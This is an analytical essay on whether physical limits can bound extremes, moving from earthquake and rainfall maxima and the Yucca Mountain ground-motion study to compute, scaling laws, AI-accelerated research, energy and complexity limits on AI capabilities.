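A single earthquake raised the statistical estimate by more than three magnitude units, a factor of about 57,000 in seismic moment. The new estimate was hardly better than the old one, because its lower 95 percent limit was 8.9 and it was no longer clear from the catalog where the curve bent.

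The comparison favors physics, but Kagan and Jackson published it after the earthquake, so the 9.3 was not a successful forecast. Kagan's earlier estimates for subduction zones, which he published from 1997 onward using moment conservation, were only 8.5 to 8.7, with an uncertainty of 0.3. Even the top of that range, 9.0, is slightly below the size of the 2011 earthquake, though an estimate of 8.5 would still have been a much better warning than 7.8.

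Kagan and Jackson acknowledge that moment conservation allows corner magnitudes from 8.5 to 9.7. The range is this wide because the corner magnitude is sensitive to the supply of strain. Raising the corner by one unit increases the total moment only about 3.2 times, so an error of a factor of two in the supply changes the corner by about 0.6. Seismologists could easily make an error that large if they misjudged how much the plates slide without earthquakes, as they did on the Kuril trench. Kagan and Jackson prefer the upper part of the range because of the number of very large earthquakes in the past 110 years, so their physical estimate also relies partly on records.

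Fault size doesn't tighten the limit much. Kagan and Jackson estimate that a magnitude 10 earthquake would need a rupture about 2,100 km long, and the seismic zone that includes Japan is about 3,000 km long. They calculate that if the corner magnitude were 10, such an earthquake could occur in that zone about every 9,000 years.

Moment conservation has a large advantage over Ruff and Kanamori's failed model because it relies on plate motion, which scientists can measure even where no large earthquake has been recorded. Ruff and Kanamori's model used the largest known earthquakes to predict a different maximum for each trench. Kagan's 1997 analysis, however, found no statistical difference in maximum earthquake size between the subduction zones he studied.

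### The case against a limit on rainfall

Rainfall has nothing equivalent to plate motion, and the National Academies' 2024 committee found no theory that sets an upper bound from first principles. Robert Horton, who had argued that a limit must exist, worked on such a theory on and off until his death in 1945. He considered the size and speed of updrafts, the sorting of raindrops and the rotation of storms, but never finished the theory. Scientists still don't know how fast an updraft can get.

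Horton also expected that large rainfalls would eventually pile up just below the limit. They haven't. Meteorologists had drawn curves over the world's rainfall records, and some took these as evidence of a bound. A 1994 National Academies report included one such curve:

R = 16.4 × D^0.48

R is the rainfall in inches and D is the duration in hours. For three days, the curve gives about 3,250 mm. In February 2007, a storm on La Réunion, a mountainous island in the Indian Ocean, exceeded the curve by 500 to more than 1,000 mm over periods of three to six days.

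The 2024 committee concluded that the statistical evidence points to unbounded, heavy-tailed distributions, but elsewhere in its report it called the question of bounds on rainfall "at best unsettled". The second statement is easier to defend, because a positive ξ shows only that the largest observed values have not begun to level off. The infinite tail beyond them comes from the fitted formula.

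Rainfall must have some upper bound, because the earth has a finite amount of water. The harder question is whether anyone can find a bound low enough to be useful. Koutsoyiannis quotes the hydrologist Lawrence Dingman, who wrote in 1994 that one can always imagine a few more molecules of water falling beyond any proposed limit. That argument does not rule out a bound, because a quantity can keep growing by smaller and smaller amounts without ever passing a certain value.

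An unbounded formula may also do little harm. In the earlier example with ξ at +0.1, the formula gives a chance of about 1 in 2 quadrillion per year of more than 10 meters of rain in a day. That much rain is probably impossible, but an engineer who designs for the 10,000-year depth of 554 mm never uses that part of the curve.

### Yucca Mountain

Earthquake engineers did use that part of the curve at Yucca Mountain, the site in Nevada that the United States chose for its most radioactive waste. They completed a probabilistic study of the shaking there in 1998, mainly to find the 10,000-year level. Later, analysts wanted to consider events with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring during the repository's 10,000-year lifetime, so they extended the results to a probability of 1 in 100 million per year:

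| Chance of exceedance per year | Peak acceleration | Peak velocity of the ground |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 g | 3 m/s |
| 1 in 10 million | 6 g | 6.5 m/s |
| 1 in 100 million | 11 g | 13 m/s |

*Extreme Ground Motions and Yucca Mountain* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2013) reports that most qualified seismologists considered the highest of these values physically impossible. At a 2004 workshop, the highest recorded near-fault velocity that participants cited was 2.6 m/s, from the 1999 earthquake in Taiwan.

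The extreme values came partly from the bell curve for ground motion, which has no upper limit. They also came from disagreement about the right model, according to *Report of the Workshop on Extreme Ground Motions at Yucca Mountain* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2006). One of the seven ground-motion experts had widened his range of uncertainty for short distances, in case all the available models were wrong. His estimates contributed about half of the total hazard from acceleration at the 1-in-a-million level. Widening the range was reasonable, but it made extreme shaking seem more likely because the calculation had no upper bound.

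Cutting off the bell curve would not have solved the problem. One analysis at the workshop found that a cutoff three standard deviations above the median would have little effect at 1 in 100 million. The 2013 report also rejects this approach, because no known analysis justified a cutoff at any particular number of standard deviations.

Seismologists therefore looked for a limit in the strength of the rock. Andrews, Hanks and Whitney (2007), in *Physical limits on ground motion at Yucca Mountain*, simulated an extreme earthquake on the Solitario Canyon Fault, next to the site. A fault can release only as much stress as the rock can hold, and they assumed that the fault released nearly all of that stress at once. They also chose rupture speeds that made the waves from different parts of the fault reinforce one another at the repository. The simulated fault slipped 15 meters, more than twice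 as much as in any known earthquake on a fault of this type.

The highest horizontal velocity was 4.3 m/s if the rock stayed perfectly elastic, and 3.6 m/s if it could yield. Even more extreme assumptions about friction could raise the velocities by a third. The elastic value would then be just under 6 m/s, still below the 6.5 m/s that the 1998 study had given a probability of 1 in 10 million.

This limit is uncertain too. Duan and Day (2010), in *Sensitivity Study of Physical Limits on Ground Motion at Yucca Mountain*, found that the limit depends on the shape of the fault deep underground and on the strength of the shallow rock. But other scientists could check the calculation, and a group of about 20 got similar results when they simulated simplified versions of the earthquake with their own programs. Their three-dimensional simulations gave peak velocities about 60% as high as the two-dimensional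 ones, so the original calculation was probably cautious.

The mountain provided further evidence. The volcanic rock around the planned tunnels contains cavities that formed as it cooled about 12.8 million years ago. Laboratory tests and simulations indicated that ground velocities of 1.0 to 2.3 m/s would damage the weaker rock, and 1.7 to 4.8 m/s the stronger rock. Geologists found no such damage. They also found precariously balanced rocks on the mountain's west face. Some of these would probably topple at a ground acceleration of about 0.5 g, and they seem to have stood for tens of thousands of years.

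Hanks and colleagues concluded that the 1998 study had overstated the hazard even at probabilities of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 per year. The physical limit had no effect at those probabilities. The error there came mainly from older formulas that predicted too much shaking.

The workshop report distinguishes shaking that has not happened at a site from shaking that can't happen there. If an event hasn't occurred in T years, its annual probability is below about 3/T, with 95 percent confidence. For the undamaged cavities, this gives an upper limit of about 1 in 4 million per year. That record is more than 100,000 times as long as a century of rainfall data, but it can't show that an event is as rare as 1 in 100 million per year. Showing that requires a physical argument or a model that engineers trust far beyond the data.

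Engineers elsewhere have the same problem. In *The challenge of defining upper bounds on earthquake ground motions*, Bommer, Abrahamson and colleagues (2004) discuss PEGASOS, a Swiss study of nuclear plants in which experts had to state upper bounds on the shaking. Fisher, Somerville and colleagues warn in *Bounds on the distribution of amplitudes in ground motion prediction models* that unbounded models may give unrealistically large values at the low probabilities used for dams and reactors.

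The Yucca Mountain case is a good reason to distrust an unbounded curve at extremely low probabilities. It is not evidence that PMP is a true maximum, because nobody has measured a physical limit on storms comparable to the measured strength of rock.

### What a physical limit needs

A physical argument works only if scientists know the limit on the underlying quantity independently of the events they are trying to bound. For earthquakes, they can test the strength of rock in a laboratory and measure plate motion by satellite. For rainfall, they have an independent limit on moisture but not on the strength of the storm.

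A physical limit also needs to account for everything that could produce the effect. McGarr's limit on earthquakes caused by fluid injection left out the strain already in the rock at Pohang. Andrews and colleagues avoided this mistake by assuming that the fault would release nearly all its stored stress, so their limit didn't depend on what might trigger the earthquake.

A limit can be correct but too high to affect a decision. The limit at Yucca Mountain mattered only for shaking with a probability below about 1 in a million per year. It would not have helped an engineer designing an ordinary dam for shaking expected once in 10,000 years on average.

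Finally, the conditions that set the limit have to last as long as the structure. The strength of the rock under Yucca Mountain will probably change little in 10,000 years. But atmospheric moisture rises 7 percent with each degree Celsius of warming, so three degrees would raise a rainfall limit based on moisture by more than a fifth, even if storms became no stronger.

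## Which limited quantity in AI could take the place of moisture or fault size?

Computing power is the most obvious candidate. Nobody can train or run an AI model without chips and electricity, and outsiders can estimate how much of both a developer has. But the physical arguments for storms and earthquakes need more than a measurable input. They rely on five things, and AI has a possible equivalent for each:

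| What the argument needs | Rainfall | Earthquakes | Candidate in AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A limited input that people can measure separately | Moisture in the air | Area of the fault, motion of the plates | Chips, power, data and money |
| A known law from the input to the effect | Rain rises in proportion to moisture | The seismic moment formula | Scaling laws |
| A record that includes near-maximum efficiency | The storm catalog | Past ruptures with large slip | The best algorithms and elicitation so far |
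| A class of comparable sites | Places with a similar climate | Faults of the same type | Other models and developers |
| Stable conditions | The climate | The rock | The way developers build AI |

### Limits on chips, power, data and money

The research group Epoch AI measures computing power in units of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million, in data centers with a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts. The world's total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that sales have grown more slowly since 2024, about 2.5-fold a year.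 If that continues, growth in the total will eventually slow to the same rate.

The supply of chips is hard to change over a year or two because new factories take years to build. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and its customers still wanted more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*.

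Power may become the tighter limit by 2030. In April 2025 Epoch AI projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts of power, as PYMNTS reported in *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* puts the largest training runs of 2030 at 4 to 16 gigawatts. Developers are moving quickly toward this scale, and the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

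Data is a much looser limit. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024) estimated that developers would have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (words or parts of words) to train on by 2030. The top of that range is 50 times the bottom, and developers can also have models generate new training data. The same analysis considered chips, power and the unavoidable delays within a training run, and concluded that a run of about 2 × 10^29 operations would be feasible by 2030, roughly 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

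Money limits how long this growth can last. Josh You writes in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and that its spending has been growing about fourfold a year. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI chips. Epoch AI calculated that if their computing power keeps growing fourfold a year and the world's total only threefold, they will have about 80 percent of it within five years. After that, they could continue at the same pace only if world investment in AI chips and data centers more than doubled every year. If investment is $1 trillion in 2027, annual doubling would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, roughly 7 percent of today's world output.

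Epoch AI thinks investment could grow that fast only if AI dramatically accelerated the economy. The limit would then depend on the capabilities it is meant to bound, which is an unusual weakness in a physical limit. A very capable AI might attract or earn the money for more chips, whereas a violent storm doesn't raise the amount of moisture that air can hold.

These limits are also looser for a single model than for the industry. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found that OpenAI and two Chinese developers used most of their research computing for experiments and other work, not final training runs. If a final training run uses a tenth of a company's research chips, the company could make the next run up to ten times as large without buying more chips.

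AI has limited inputs that people can measure, but most published estimates describe how much growth is feasible, not the most that is possible. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that current trends in computing, investment, data, hardware and energy can all continue until 2030. It lists supply bottlenecks, changes in regulation or investor sentiment, and the automation of AI research as the most likely causes of a change in these trends. Estimates of this kind resemble the 100-year dew point that meteorologists use as "maximum" moisture, which is not a true upper limit either.

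### The missing law from computation to ability

Scaling laws are formulas that relate the resources used in training to the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token of text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a well-known one:

Loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model.
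- D is the number of tokens in the training data.

For a model with 70 billion parameters (N) trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (D), the formula gives a loss of about 1.94. The computation needed is roughly proportional to N × D, so a developer with ten times as much computation can multiply both N and D by about 3.2, which lowers the loss to about 1.86.

Under the formula, the loss stays above 1.69 however large N and D become, because text is partly unpredictable. The fall from 1.94 to 1.86 means that the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token rises from about 14 to 15 percent. Neither the limit nor this fall shows whether the larger model can design a protein or break into a computer network. Engineers have a similar problem when they predict the shaking at a dam from an earthquake's magnitude, but they can use thousands of recordings from earthquakes of different sizes,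 while no comparable data exist for a model larger than any yet built.

Researchers have therefore tried to track abilities directly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model can complete about half the time. METR originally found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months. For models released in 2024 and 2025, it has doubled about every 3.5 months, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

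These trends allow a rough estimate of the missing law. Suppose that task length grows as effective compute raised to some power *a*. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, which let a developer get the same result with less. Suppose also that computation has grown fourfold a year, and that better algorithms have been worth another factor of three, so effective compute has grown 12 times a year:

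| Time horizon doubles every | Growth per year | Exponent *a* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 months | 3.3 times | log 3.3 / log 12 = 0.48 |
| 3.5 months | 10.8 times | log 10.8 / log 12 = 0.96 |

An exponent between about 0.5 and 1 would therefore fit the record. But this relation is weaker than the table that gives the moisture in saturated air, because it assumes that effective compute caused all of the improvement. If better tools and prompting contributed another factor of two each year, the exponents would fall to about 0.37 and 0.75. Most of the tasks are also in programming, where developers have concentrated their efforts.

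Other measures don't settle the exponent. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures of ability over time. On three of them, the best fit was two straight lines, one for ordinary models and a steeper one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Several other curves fitted almost as well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The fourth measure showed no acceleration.

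### Whether anyone has come close to maximum efficiency

The AI equivalent of a near-maximum storm in the catalog would be a developer that already gets almost as much capability from each unit of computation as anyone ever will.

The evidence suggests that no developer is close to this limit. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year, and the confidence interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to gains of 5.3 to 1.8 times. If the highest recorded storm efficiency were doubling every eight months, meteorologists would not conclude that storms had reached their limit.

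Better elicitation, through techniques such as improved prompting, giving the model tools and choosing the best of several answers, has brought further gains. Davidson, Denain, Villalobos and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, measured these gains as the extra training computation that would have produced the same improvement. Most of the techniques they studied were worth more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some more than twentyfold. When a technique required extra training, that training typically used less than 1 percent of the computation of the original run.

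Those figures describe models several years old, and the gains differ by task, but later developments went in the same direction. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a sudden jump in performance, followed by improvement two to three times as fast as before. Developers had made several changes within a few months, including more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and more computation for each answer, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Few people had allowed for the combined effect, and they could not have predicted it from the chips alone.

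### A PMP calculation for AI

A calculation for AI modeled on the PMP formula would take the longest task that today's best model can complete and scale it up to the most effective compute anyone could have:

Maximum task length = today's task length × (C × A × E)^*a*

- C is the possible increase in training computation.
- A is the possible gain from better algorithms.
- E is the possible gain from elicitation, measured as its equivalent in training computation.
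- *a* is the exponent that links effective compute to task length.

As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose that over the period the bound has to cover, computation could increase by a factor of 10, algorithms could add a factor of 3, and elicitation could add a factor of 10. Effective compute could then increase by a factor of 10 × 3 × 10, or 300. The bound would be about 17 times today's task length with an exponent of 0.5 (the square root of 300) and 300 times with an exponent of 1.

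If the best model can now complete a task that takes a person one eight-hour day, the bound is between 17 and 300 working days, and 300 working days is more than a year of full-time work. A regulator might treat these two results very differently.

The inputs are uncertain too, but most of them matter less:

| Assumption | Effective compute | Bound if *a* is 0.5 | Bound if *a* is 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
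| Original example | 300 times | 17 times | 300 times |
| Computation rises 5 times, not 10 | 150 times | 12 times | 150 times |
| Algorithms contribute 10 times, not 3 | 1,000 times | 32 times | 1,000 times |
| Elicitation contributes 3 times, not 10 | 90 times | 9 times | 90 times |
| Elicitation contributes 30 times, not 10 | 900 times | 30 times | 900 times |

Halving the growth in computation lowers the bound by at most half, while changing the exponent from 1 to 0.5 lowers it by a factor of 17. Computation is already the best-measured input in the formula, so perfect information about chips would remove only a small part of the uncertainty.

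The exponent matters so much because the calculation extrapolates so far. If effective compute could only double, exponents of 0.5 and 1 would give bounds of 1.4 and 2, which are close enough for many purposes. In PMP, analysts cap the increase in moisture at 50 percent, so rain that rose twice as fast as moisture would exceed the formula's result by at most a third. Dam engineers can accept a partly wrong law because they stay close to the storms they have measured. The same kind of error makes the answer useless over a 300-fold extrapolation.

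### AI that speeds up AI research

The illustration also treats computation and algorithms as independent, just as the PMP formula treats a storm's strength as independent of its moisture. This assumption fails for AI if better models help researchers find better algorithms.

METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026 to assess whether AI R&D had accelerated there. They interviewed about 15 employees and analyzed internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

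The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to AI assistance.

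In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated that doubling the growth rate of effective compute would require algorithms to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the gains from algorithms. If it grows twice as fast while training computation grows at its old rate, algorithms have to make up the difference. If they provided a share *s* of the earlier growth, they must now improve 1 + 1/*s* times as fast. This gives 3 for a share of one-half and 2.5 for a share of two-thirds, which matches Cotra's estimate.

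In the illustration, algorithms contributed a factor of 3. If they improved 2.5 to 3 times as fast over the same period, they would contribute 3^2.5 to 3^3, or about 16 to 27:

| Pace of algorithmic progress | Effective compute | Bound if *a* is 0.5 | Bound if *a* is 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old rate | 300 times | 17 times | 300 times |
| 2.5 times as fast | about 1,560 times | 39 times | 1,560 times |
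| 3 times as fast | 2,700 times | 52 times | 2,700 times |

This correction raises the bound by a factor of 2 to 9, whereas the equivalent correction in the earlier rainfall example raised the maximum by 10 to 20 percent at the original site. The effect could also compound, since faster progress produces better models, which may speed up research further.

Limits on chips slow this process, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cotra used a simple model in which labor and computing for experiments matter equally. In that model, making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times as much labor. Good ideas also become harder to find, so the labor needed keeps rising, and Cotra's rough estimate for late 2026 was a tenfold increase. Anthropic's staff had informally reported an increase of about twelvefold. But limits on chips do not set a maximum speed. In the same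 model, with no extra chips for experiments, a hundredfold increase in labor would still make algorithms improve ten times as fast. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the following year.

Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous writer, offers another explanation for the public evidence, which is that OpenAI and Anthropic may have adopted the same kind of training at different times. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025.

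That explanation fits the public scores well, but it must be weighed against internal data that METR saw and nostalgebraist did not. METR itself thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that a single jump would fit Anthropic's public models alone, but not its unreleased ones. The lasting change in slope that nostalgebraist proposes could fit both.

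An upper bound based on the old rate of progress would have been too low whichever side of the dispute is right. If METR is right, the factors in the formula are not independent, and if nostalgebraist is right, a new training method can double a developer's rate of progress within a few months.

### Comparable developers and changing conditions

The two speed-ups suggest how something like storm transposition might work for AI. An analyst in early 2025 could have correctly reasoned that whatever had happened at OpenAI could happen at Anthropic, since both companies trained similar models on similar chips.

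Transposition also affects how to read METR's estimate of the acceleration, which falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when the data include models from all developers. The lower figure may describe the industry better, but engineers who move storms from valley to valley look for the largest storm, not the average one. An upper bound for a developer should therefore start from the fastest acceleration of any comparable developer.

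The method doesn't help bound the capabilities of the leading developer's models. An engineer's catalog may contain a larger storm from a neighboring valley, but no one has yet built a model more capable than the leader's. Companies that are behind can still use other developers' models as a warning.

Conditions have also changed too often for old trends to be a safe guide. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40 percent that October. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174 in November 2026, again above the earlier trend for reasoning models. The AI trend changed substantially within two years, less time than it takes to design and build a dam, whereas dew points along the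 Gulf Coast took decades to rise enough to matter.

### Short periods and fixed models

Bounds based on inputs become much more useful when they cover less. The same formula can be applied to narrower questions, again with computation growing 4 times a year, algorithms contributing a factor of 3 a year and elicitation contributing up to 10 times at any moment:

| What the bound covers | Effective compute | Bound on task length |
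| --- | --- | --- |
| New models over the next year | 120 times | 11 to 120 times |
| New models over the next three months | 19 times | 4 to 19 times |
| One existing model | 10 times | 3 to 10 times |
| One existing model with fixed tools, prompting and computing time | 1 | No increase |

For a model that already exists, the training computation is known and the algorithms that produced it are fixed. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from elicitation. If the developer also controls the tools and computing time, and nobody can copy the model and modify it, the developer can measure what the model does under those conditions with little extrapolation. The bound then depends on enforcing those conditions.

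Hardware limits work best for the related question of how much a known model can do in total. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculated how many tokens per second the world's Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. These chips made up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

The calculation is close to real physics, because a chip has to perform a known number of operations and move a known amount of data from memory to produce a token, and it can do neither faster than its design allows. The slower of the two limits its output. For requests of 8,000 tokens with answers of 1,000, Epoch AI's theoretical total was 36 billion tokens a second. It then compared its method with 111 test runs, in which the chips reached about 65 percent of their stated computing speed and 30 percent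 of their stated memory speed. Adjusting for those rates lowered the total to 20 billion. For much longer requests, common when models work as agents, the total was only 500 million.

Epoch AI assumed that each user needs at least 35 tokens a second. At that speed, 20 billion tokens a second could run about 570 million copies of the model at once, and 500 million tokens a second could run about 14 million. A government could work out this upper bound from sales records, and it should hold until someone installs more chips. Epoch AI expects the capacity for a fixed model to grow by a factor of about 3.4 each year.

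Software can loosen even this limit. In one common technique, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model only checks them, which raises output 1.6 to 2 times. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times while raw computing power grew 2.6 times. Counting only chips would have underestimated the growth in output by nearly half.

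A limit on tokens also restricts how much work a model can do, but not how difficult that work can be. It could show that a developer cannot run a billion copies of a model next month, but it could not rule out a single copy designing a dangerous virus, because that might take only a tiny fraction of the available chips.

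## Can computational hardness or physical law cap what an AI can do?

A bound based on the world's stock of chips goes out of date as factories deliver more. The laws of physics and mathematics don't change, and they apply to every AI system regardless of its design. Physics also sets a minimum on the resources each step of a computation uses. But turning that minimum into a cap on ability requires knowing how many steps a task takes, which usually nobody knows.

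### The minimum energy of a computation

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

E = k × T × ln 2

- k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin.
- T is the absolute temperature, about 300 kelvins in a warm room.

The result is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. One gigawatt for a year supplies about 3.2 × 10^16 joules, enough for 10^37 erasures.

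Today's chips are nowhere near this efficient. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI imply about 900,000 H100 chips per gigawatt, and an H100 performs at most about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second. Each operation therefore uses about 400 million times the energy of a single erasure at Landauer's limit. An operation involves many erasures, so suppose that it needs 1,000:

| Computation | Operations |
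| --- | --- |
| Training GPT-4, released in 2023 | 2 × 10^25 |
| One gigawatt for a year on H100s at full speed | 3 × 10^28 |
| Largest training run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030 | 2 × 10^29 |
| One gigawatt for a year at Landauer's limit | 10^34 |

The largest training runs of 2026 presumably lie between the first row and the third, so the limit is at least 50,000 times too high to affect them. Moving from H100s to the limit would multiply computation by about 400,000. If task length grows as computation to the power of 0.5 to 1, as in the earlier PMP-style formula, a model that can now do one day's work could do tasks that take between 2.5 and 1,600 working years. This range does not account for improvements in algorithms.

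This limit, however, covers only erasure. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle avoid nearly all erasures by running its intermediate steps backward once it has the answer.

The human brain gives a simpler reason to doubt that energy limits can usefully cap what an AI can do. It runs on about 20 watts, so any correct limit must allow at least expert human ability at that power, and a gigawatt is 50 million times as much. Many of the abilities that worry governments, such as knowing how to make a biological weapon, are ones that some people already have.

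### Proofs that a problem is hard

Complexity theory, the study of how many steps a problem requires, could in principle supply a numerical cap on what an AI can do. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can easily check a proposed group, but no known method finds one significantly faster than trying every possible group.

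The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly, and the class NP contains those whose solutions it can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. Most theorists believe that P and NP are different, meaning that some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly, but nobody had proved it by early December 2026. Fortnow does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, by a person or a machine, but the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote in late November that a proof was not far off.

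A proof that P ≠ NP would limit AI less than it might seem to, because it would show only that no fast method solves *every* case of certain problems exactly. Fortnow points out that programs and neural networks could still work well on the cases people care about. The traveling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a list of cities, is as hard as anything in NP, yet programs have found the shortest routes through tens of thousands of places.

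Approximate answers are often good enough too. The Unique Games Conjecture became a theorem in October 2026. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, recalls expecting in January that a proof was still 10 to 20 years away. The theorem implies that, for many problems, no fast method can guarantee a better approximation than the standard methods unless P = NP. One of these problems is to split a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A known method always achieves at least 87.8 percent of the best possible result, and the theorem rules out any higher guarantee. But someone limited to 87.8 percent of the best result in the worst case could still do damage.

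Theorists have often had to rely on assumptions about hardness, and one of the most widely used has turned out to be false. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n variables can be set to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each. Trying every choice takes 2^n attempts. The exponential time hypothesis, proposed in 1999, holds that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes proofs that the hypothesis is false, which OpenAI and Anthropic both published in October 2026. A month later two researchers published a more elementary proof, according to Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

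The refutation removed support for many other hardness results, though those results may still be true. It gave nobody a faster program. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The algorithm also brings no improvement for the traveling salesman problem.

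AI systems have also begun to prove lower bounds, which theorists had found extremely difficult. One is for the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that, according to Anthropic's proof, the number of additions and multiplications needed for an n × n grid grows at least as fast as exp(c × (log n)^(4/3)), for some constant c. The best known method needs about 2^n. For a grid of 1,000 by 1,000, with natural logarithms and c set to 1, the proved minimum is about 500,000 steps, fewer than it would take to read the grid's million entries. The best known method takes about 10^301 steps.

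A second bound applies to AI itself, because training consists largely of multiplying matrices. The ordinary method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^3 steps. According to *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026), OpenAI proved in November that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4. For 10,000 × 10,000 matrices, that means 10^9 steps instead of 10^12, ignoring constant factors. Those factors may make the faster method useless in practice, but the theorem's upper bound on efficiency still leaves room for a thousandfold improvement.

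### Codes designed to be hard to break

Cryptographers have come closest to a working bound based on hardness. They choose which cases of a problem to use, so only those cases need to be hard. The widely used cipher AES-128, for example, has 2^128 possible keys, and its users pick one at random.

By Landauer's limit, trying every key would take 31 gigawatts for a year if testing each key took only one erasure. With a more realistic 1,000 erasures per key, it would take about nine times the world's electricity output. The physics is solid, but the argument gives a bound only if attackers have no shortcut that lets them skip most of the keys. Nobody has proved that AES has no such shortcut. Cryptographers believe it has none because skilled people have searched for decades without finding one.

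In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a shortcut for attacking HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures meant to withstand quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model, working with one researcher who was not an expert in the field, needed about 60 hours and $100,000. HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and the attack exploits a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had used before.

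Anthropic gives the cost of attacking a small version, HAWK-256, before and after. The Hacker News (2026) gives estimates for the two full-size versions. Landauer's limit turns these into minimum energies, assuming one erasure per step:

| Version | Steps before | Minimum energy | Steps after | Minimum energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 0.05 joules | 2^38 | less than a billionth of a joule |
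| Smaller full-size version | 2^150 | over 6,000 years of the world's energy use | 2^108 | 260,000 kWh, about what 25 American homes use in a year |
| Larger full-size version | 2^288 | 10^32 years of the sun's output | 2^182 | 18 months of the sun's output |

For the smaller full-size version, physics alone ruled out an attack by the older method but doesn't rule out the new one, because the estimated number of steps fell by a factor of 4 trillion while the energy needed to erase a bit stayed the same. An attack would still be impractical today, since even one operation per step at the efficiency of an H100 would take three times the world's yearly electricity.

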